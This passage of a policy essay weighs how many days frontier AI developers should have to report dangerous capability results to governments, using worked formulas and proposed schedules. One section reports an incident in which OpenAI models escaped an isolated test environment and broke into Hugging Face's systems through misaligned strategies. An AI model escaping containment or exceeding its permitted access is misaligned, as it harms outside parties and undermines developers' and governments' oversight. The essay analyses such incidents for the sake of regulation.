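Rare disasters are also easy to miss in averages. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates developing or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train can run on a few, and a government may be unable to prove to others that every copy is gone. Barnett adds that governments may not know when they have reached a point of no return.

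A seven-day wait might do almost no harm in 99 cases out of 100, but in the other case thieves might copy the weights during that week. This is a good argument against long delays. But Barnett considers training such a model dangerous in itself, even if the company never releases it. A government that agrees would want to be told before training starts, so shortening the deadline after a test from seven days to three wouldn't be enough.

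### How long outsiders have waited

The public usually learns about an internal model when its developer chooses to say something. The known dates give only a rough idea of how long that takes:

- **August and November 2025:** METR's tests mean that OpenAI had GPT-5 for at least three weeks before its August release, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for at least two weeks before its November release.
- **May to August 2026:** OpenAI began training one experimental model on May 7 and another on June 11. It gave those dates in a talk on August 5, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. That was 90 days after the first training run started and 55 days after the second.
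- **August 2026:** OpenAI's first warning about GPT-6 Astra, which staff were already using, came 27 days before the model's system card.
- **November 2026:** OpenAI's published losses included an internal model that was ahead of GPT-6.2. The public learned its loss, but not what it could do.

The 90-day and 55-day gaps begin with training, so they overstate how long staff had a useful model. The 2025 gaps begin with outside testing, so they understate that time. A capability report should include the day staff first used the model for real work, which none of these dates marks.

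In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says the public needs more information and that it plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, monitoring its research and reporting incidents. These evaluators could learn of Monday's result within hours, but that would help a government only if they were free to pass the result on.

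### Who knew what in July 2026?

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research model it used only internally. Although this was an incident rather than a capability milestone, the companies have published unusually precise dates for it.

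| Date in 2026 | Who knew or reported what |
|---|---|
| July 4 | After an outage, OpenAI deals with a break-in by its own AI agents on an internal software server and reports the flaw they used to the software's maker |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that autonomous AI agents have attacked it; OpenAI contacts the company |
| July 19 | OpenAI identifies a second attack on its server and starts revoking stolen credentials |
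| July 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learns that it already has, and realizes that its own models were responsible |
| By July 22 | OpenAI has told the public |
| August 5 | OpenAI presents a detailed timeline at Black Hat, a security conference |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full report, as Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, describes |

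OpenAI told the public within about two days of realizing that it was responsible, so a 72-hour deadline starting on July 20 would have changed little. Most of the delay came before then. If a law had required a report on the July 4 break-in, a 72-hour notice would have been due on July 7, nine days before Hugging Face's announcement, and a 15-day notice on July 19, three days after the announcement.

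It's much less certain that a July 7 notice would have prevented anything. An official might have asked OpenAI whether its agents could still get out, or might have filed the notice as a software outage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security issue and only later understood that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. An early notice could easily have left out the misalignment, which was the most important part, so OpenAI would have needed to file a supplemental report.

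One incident also can't show how long a developer needs to recognize a milestone. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack and announced the attack before OpenAI knew the cause. An outside company couldn't do that with a developer's test score.

### Using an early notice

A government office could respond to Monday's result by running its own tests on the model. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, each tested Claude Opus 4.6 within a week, but they were preparing for a planned release, so access had presumably been arranged. METR says that one time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and that an unreleased model requires extra work on access controls and technical faults.

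Suppose a government test takes ten days. If the company reports on day 7, officials have their own result on day 17. With a three-day window, they would have it on day 13. A company that waited for its next quarterly summary would report on about day 45, on average, and officials would have their result on about day 55. Moving from quarterly reports to a seven-day window therefore saves about 38 days, and shortening the window to three days saves another four.

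Even those four days matter only if testers are free to start. If they are busy for the next month, testing will start no sooner with a notice on day 3 than with one on day 7. IFP describes policymakers as "poorly equipped to measure, understand, and forecast" changes in the pace of AI research. It recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, along with the power to advise senior officials directly.

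A warning can reach defenders faster when it concerns a particular flaw. OpenAI reported the July 4 flaw directly to the software's maker, without waiting for a government office to work out who needed to know. An office could still help by warning other organizations that use the same software.

The government may also be able to restrict a model. The Commerce Department used export-control powers to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking ability, according to Representative Ted Lieu in his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). But such restrictions don't necessarily stop the developer's own staff from using the model. Clearer emergency powers exist only in bills, including the FRONTIER Act and the one Lieu introduced with Moran on July 23.

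Early notice is worth little if nobody can test the model, warn anyone or restrict its use. The usual reply is that a dated record still helps later. Officials could compare when different companies reached the same milestone, or find out how long a developer had known about a danger before something went wrong. Cotra and Denain could spot the change in OpenAI's losses only because the company published figures for models going back several years.

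This is a good reason to require records, but a weaker reason to set a very short deadline. If a company logs a test result on Monday and sends the log a month later, the log will be just as useful to an investigator the following year, provided the dates are accurate. A short deadline mainly makes it harder to get away with false dates, because the company has to commit to its account before it knows how events will turn out.

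## How many days should a developer have?

A developer with a surprising test result can report it at once and risk a false alarm, or check it first and lose time if the result is real. Four estimates are enough to compare the two choices.

### Report now or check first?

Let *p* be the chance that the result is real, *t* the number of days that checking would take, *d* the cost of each day's delay if the result is real, and *f* the cost of a false alarm. A developer that reports now pays only if the result is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *f*. A developer that checks first pays only if the result is real, so its expected cost is *p* × *d* × *t*. Reporting now is cheaper when

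*p* > *f* / (*f* + *d* × *t*)

Only the ratio of *f* to *d* matters, so we can set *d* to 1 and measure the harm of a false alarm in days of delay. Suppose checking takes 14 days and a false alarm does as much harm as ten days of delay. The developer should report now if the chance that the result is real is above 10/24, or about 42 percent. If the notice is confidential and the developer can correct it without penalty, a false alarm might do only as much harm as one day of delay. The threshold then falls to 1/15, or about 7 percent.

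The developer would keep checking in either case, so the formula only determines whether the government hears before or after the checks. It also shows that Congress can greatly reduce the consequences of a false alarm reported in good faith, though it can't make a test result more likely to be real.

A developer left to itself would wait too long, because it bears most of the harm from a false alarm and little of the harm from delay. If it counts only a tenth of the harm from each day of delay, *d* is 0.1, and with a ten-day false alarm it won't report until it is 88 percent sure. This is the main reason for a legal deadline. Another remedy is a safe harbor from liability for developers that report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests modeling it on environmental and financial regulation.

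The formula assumes that a check catches every false result, which it often doesn't. If a check would catch only a share *s* of false results, waiting for it avoids only that share of false alarms and is harder to justify, so *s* × *f* replaces *f* in the formula. A 14-day check that catches half of false results lowers the 42 percent line to 26 percent.

It also assumes that the recipient acts on early notice. If the office acts on only one notice in ten, an earlier notice is worth a tenth as much, and the line rises from 7 percent back to 42 percent even when a false alarm wastes only one day.

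This is also the best way to understand the worry about too many weak reports. If companies send twice as many notices as officials can examine, half go unread, and the 7 percent line rises to 12.5 percent. Officials could limit the damage by reading notices about the most serious abilities first. Singer and colleagues list this kind of triage, for incident reports, among the choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53.

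### Six windows compared

Kolt and colleagues asked in 2024 whether developers should report "n days or weeks" before or after deployment, or when a model crosses a threshold, but didn't settle on an answer. Some later proposals aren't much more exact. OpenAI wants Congress to require "prompt written notice" when a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Until "prompt" is defined, it could mean an hour or a month.

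The table uses the earlier example of 100 surprising scores to roughly compare the reporting windows that lawmakers and researchers have chosen. Fifty of the scores are real. Reruns expose 25 false ones on day 5, and expert review exposes another 20 on day 20. The table assumes that every score arrives on a Monday, except in the quarterly row, where scores arrive at random times. The window starts when the score arrives, and the company reports at the deadline, leaving out any score it has disproved by then. Harms are measured in days of delay.

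| Window | Wait | False alarms sent | Total cost if a false alarm costs 10 days | Total cost if it costs 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 day | 50 | 550 | 100 |
| 72 hours | 3 days | 50 | 650 | 200 |
| Four business days | 4 days | 50 | 700 | 250 |
| Seven days | 7 days | 25 | 600 | 375 |
| 15 days | 15 days | 25 | 1,000 | 775 |
| Quarterly | 45 days on average | About 11 | About 2,360 | About 2,260 |

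These inputs are invented, but with others, too, extra time would reduce false alarms only if a check finished during it. No check finishes between day 1 and day 4, so the company gains nothing by waiting those extra days. By day 7 the reruns have removed half of the false alarms, and if a false alarm is worse than 12 days of delay, seven days is the best of the short windows. Quarterly reporting is best only if a false alarm is worse than about 134 days of delay.

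#### One day or three

None of the researchers or lawmakers discussed here proposes a 24-hour deadline for capabilities in general. The state laws reserve it for incidents that could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The case for using it more widely is that some results need almost no interpretation. If a model has broken into the current version of a popular browser, the company can describe that in a paragraph the same day. A day is also enough for some planned safety work. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before deploying it widely inside the company.

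But that review had a known start, while a surprising score can arrive on a Saturday night. A one-day deadline would turn every odd result into an emergency. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously, and this deadline would make that problem worse. It makes sense for a short list of unmistakable results, but it is a bad default.

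New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act all use a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The same deadline for capability milestones would be convenient, because large developers will need staff who can meet it from January anyway. Three days are enough to look for an obvious grading bug and read some of the logs. But a score may need a second run before it is reliable, whereas an incident usually leaves evidence of what happened. So 72 hours works better if it starts when a second run confirms the first.

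#### Four business days or seven

Americans for Responsible Innovation chose four business days for reporting material changes in the automation of AI research. That deadline suits the figures the group wants, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work, because a company can read them from its own records during office hours. It suits test results less well, because the number of calendar days a company gets depends on when the score arrives, and there is no safety reason for that difference. In the example, a company that gets its score on Monday must report by Friday, a day before the reruns finish. If the score arrived on Thursday, the company would have six calendar days, enough to finish the reruns.

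The seven-day deadline in Moran's bill avoids this problem, since every week contains the same number of days. A week is long enough to repeat most automated tests and short enough that the model probably won't have changed much. The best argument against a week is that it is too long for some abilities and too short for others. If the model has found a security hole in hospital software, the software's maker could have spent those days fixing it. But repeating tests for a week can't show whether the model helps novices make a virus.

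#### Fifteen days or a quarter

California gives developers 15 days to report incidents. In the example, allowing 15 days instead of 7 to report a capability adds eight days of delay and removes no false alarms, because no check finishes between day 7 and day 15. In other cases, the extra time might let an outside evaluator give a second opinion, since several of the reviews described earlier took two weeks or less.

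Two weeks makes more sense for revising a safety case, a structured argument that using a model internally is acceptably safe. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would have developers write a safety case and send a new one within 14 days if a more capable model or a serious incident undermines the original. The revision takes work because the developer has to explain why its safeguards are still adequate. Holding back Monday's score until that explanation is ready would be a mistake.

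Quarterly reports avoid most disputes about when the reporting window opened. Charnock and colleagues think a fixed schedule is probably easier to enforce and verify. It also lets developers avoid preparing the report in the rush before a model's release.

Quarterly reports are also defensible on safety grounds if a company's safeguards are always strong enough for any model it could plausibly build in the next six months, because officials can then learn enough about June's model from a report on March's. But if METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 2.8 times in six. Few companies could honestly promise safeguards with that much margin, and a sudden jump in ability would use it up sooner.

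A developer could have a new model internally for weeks and announce it before the next quarterly report is due. According to Delaney and colleagues, an early version of Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from February 24, 2026, 42 days before the company announced the model on April 7. The average wait for a quarterly report is slightly longer than that. Charnock and colleagues reasonably combine the two systems. They would require a report after any significant change in how a developer uses its internal models, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

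### Notify, confirm, correct

Much of the disagreement about how long the deadline should be comes from expecting one report to be both early and reliable. In a staged design, the developer sends a short initial notice, finishes checking by a fixed date, and then sends a supplemental report that confirms, corrects or withdraws the notice. If the developer still doesn't know by that date whether it has reached the milestone, it has to describe what it has ruled out and commit to a new date.

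Here is one workable schedule for three very different milestones:

| Milestone | Initial notice | Confirmation date | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability found by automated tests | 72 hours after a second run agrees; 24 hours after a break-in to a fully updated product | 30 days after the first score | Flaws go straight to the software's maker |
| Biological-weapons uplift that needs a human trial | 7 days after a two-week expert check | 120 days after the notice | Interim report if the trial runs late |
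| AI research automation that builds up gradually | No separate notice | None | Quarterly figures, plus a filing within four business days of a material change |

A company could defeat the first stage with boilerplate, such as the same "cannot rule out" notice for every new model. To prevent this, each notice should give the score, the previous model's score, the most likely innocent explanation and the company's estimate of the chance that the result is real. Officials could then check the estimates over time. If a company wrote "10 percent" on 20 notices, about two of those results should turn out to be real. If eight do, the company has been playing down its results.

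Delaney and colleagues similarly recommend that developers use full risk reports to present the strongest counterarguments to their own safety conclusions and to explain any missing evidence. Without that explanation, officials can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment.

#### A hacking ability

Suppose automated tests on Monday, March 1, 2027, suggest that a model can break into industrial control systems. A second run gives the same result at noon on Wednesday, so the notice is due at noon on Saturday. The company has until March 31 to confirm the result, a few days longer than OpenAI took to confirm GPT-6 Astra's abilities after its first announcement. If engineers discover on March 18 that the test answers had leaked into the training data, the company withdraws the notice and officials close the file.

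Early notice is most valuable here because other people can use it, but it is also the notice a company would most fear leaking. The company can reduce that risk by leaving the method of attack out of the notice and sending details of each flaw only to whoever can fix it. Kolt and colleagues also propose "differential disclosure", in which developers tell only some government bodies about a dangerous ability. In this example, the developer would tell the cybersecurity agency, which needs to know, but not an education department.

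#### Help with a biological weapon

When confirmation needs a human trial that lasts months, the company can use the formula twice to decide when to report. Suppose a model does surprisingly well on questions about laboratory work, and the company thinks there is a 20 percent chance it could really help someone make a weapon. A two-week expert check would expose 80 percent of false results. If a false alarm is as harmful as ten days of delay, the threshold for reporting immediately is 8/(8 + 14), or 36 percent. The company's estimate is below that, so it should check first.

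Of 100 such results, 20 are real and 80 are false. The check removes 64 of the false ones, which leaves 20 real results out of 36, so a result that passes the check is 56 percent likely to be real. That is above the threshold for reporting without waiting for a 90-day trial, which is 10/(10 + 90), or 10 percent, so the company should report before the trial begins.

This is why the window in the table starts after the expert check. If the law limited the delay from a false alarm to one day, the first line would fall to about 5 percent, and the company should report before that check. A legislature that trusted its confidentiality rules could reasonably choose the earlier trigger.

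The initial notice should describe how the company will run the trial and when it will finish. Delaney and colleagues cite a trial that Anthropic ran with a version of Mythos Preview trained without the usual refusals. It compared people using that model with people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 and people with no model. A design like this shows how much more the new model helps people than an older one does.

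By the time a trial ends, the company may well have a better model. Restarting the trial for each successor would be wasteful and would discourage companies from running trials at all. Delaney and colleagues let developers refer to recent costly studies while the results remain valid. Developers can safely rely on an earlier positive result, since a more capable successor will probably help novices at least as much, but a negative result goes out of date much faster.

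#### Automated AI research

The formula helps little when an ability builds up gradually. A company can tell from its records how much research its models are doing, so a false alarm is unlikely, but there may be no particular day when the models reached the milestone.

Suppose autonomous work takes up 20 percent of a company's research computing in January and rises by 2.5 percentage points a month. If the law set a single milestone at 50 percent, the government would receive no report for a year. It would then get an urgent notice about a change from 49 to 51 percent, which is no more important than the earlier one from 47 to 49. If the monthly figures were noisy, they might rise above 50 percent and fall back below it several times.

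Quarterly filings would show 20 percent, then 27.5, then 35. The law could also require a filing whenever the figure has risen ten points since the last report. At 2.5 points a month, the company would never have to send this extra filing, because the figure would rise only 7.5 points between quarterly ones. If growth doubled to five points a month, the extra filing would be due after two months, and officials would learn of the faster growth about a month before the next quarterly filing.

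The law has to measure change since the last filing. If it counted only the change within a single week, a company gaining five points a month would add little more than one point each week and never have to report early.

Delaney and colleagues also use quarterly reports as a backstop, in case many small changes add up to a large one. They don't require early updates for minor changes, such as a single new tool or a corrected bug. Charnock and colleagues warn that significant changes may be frequent enough to tempt companies into rushed or improper reports. Both groups would match a report's depth to the size of the change, so a company with little news could mostly reaffirm its last report.

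The figures themselves need to be hard to manipulate. Delaney and colleagues suggest comparing spending on AI models for research with researchers' salaries, and comparing the computing power used for human-designed experiments with that used for AI-designed ones. An auditor could check the first comparison against invoices and payroll.

A company might also relabel autonomous work as supervised. Americans for Responsible Innovation would test this partly by asking whether the volume and speed of the AI's output let a supervisor properly assess each action. If one engineer approves 2,000 changes in an eight-hour day, she has about 14 seconds for each, and calling that supervision would be misleading.

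### Smaller developers

A company with 30 employees may have nobody who can stop other work to write a report. Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover only developers that have used at least 10^26 computing operations on a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Moran's bill could cover smaller developers, because it also applies to anyone who fine-tunes a covered model (trains it further) or otherwise modifies it in a way that brings it over a threshold. A small team that made a general model highly skilled at hacking might be covered.

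*The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a commentary on a draft federal bill, describes a compromise in which smaller developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It approves of the lighter rules but says sorting companies by revenue is flawed, because Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with more than $3 billion in funding and no revenue, could count as small while training a very large model.

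The danger from a capability doesn't depend on how many people work at the company, so a small developer shouldn't get more time to send the first paragraph. It could fairly get more time to confirm the result, or free help from a government testing team. For instance, it might have 60 days instead of 30 to finish confirming a hacking capability, as long as it limited use of the model in the meantime.

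### A window that can shrink

A deadline that makes sense in 2027 may be far too long in 2029. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, IFP, 2026) describes scenarios in which leaps like the one Claude Mythos made in hacking come every week or every day. If they came weekly, a quarterly report would cover 13 of them.

One way to keep a reporting window up to date is to adjust its length so that models always improve by the same amount while it is open. If time horizons double every 120 days, they grow by about 4 percent in a seven-day window. If they doubled every 60 days, the same growth would take three and a half days, and if they doubled every 12 days, about 17 hours.

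Only the deadline for the initial notice can shrink like this. People in a human trial won't learn laboratory work any faster because AI research has sped up, and officials will still need time to read. The confirmation dates should stay roughly where they are unless automated checks become much better. Quarterly filings could become monthly, but if research moved at ten times the present pace, keeping up would require a filing every nine days. Stationing officials inside the company would make more sense by then.

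Adjusting the reporting window by formula would be risky because measures of AI progress disagree. OpenAI's pretraining loss recently fell seven times as fast as before, so a regulator that tied the window to it would have cut seven days to one. Epoch AI's index showed no recent speed-up as of August, so a regulator using that index would have left the window at seven days. An official should decide whether to change the window and publish the reasons.

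But ordinary rulemaking may be too slow. Under the FRONTIER Act, a change to the thresholds that determine which models and companies the law covers couldn't take effect until at least 180 days after publication. If a shorter reporting window also had to wait 180 days, the time horizon METR measures could almost triple in the meantime.

Moran's bill provides part of the answer by letting the Secretary of Commerce set any period up to seven days for the initial report. Congress could make that power quicker to use and harder to abuse by writing the options into the statute. The statute might let the Secretary shorten the deadline from seven days to 72 hours, or from 72 hours to 24, with two weeks' notice to companies. Each cut would lapse after a year unless the Secretary published new evidence that progress was still fast.
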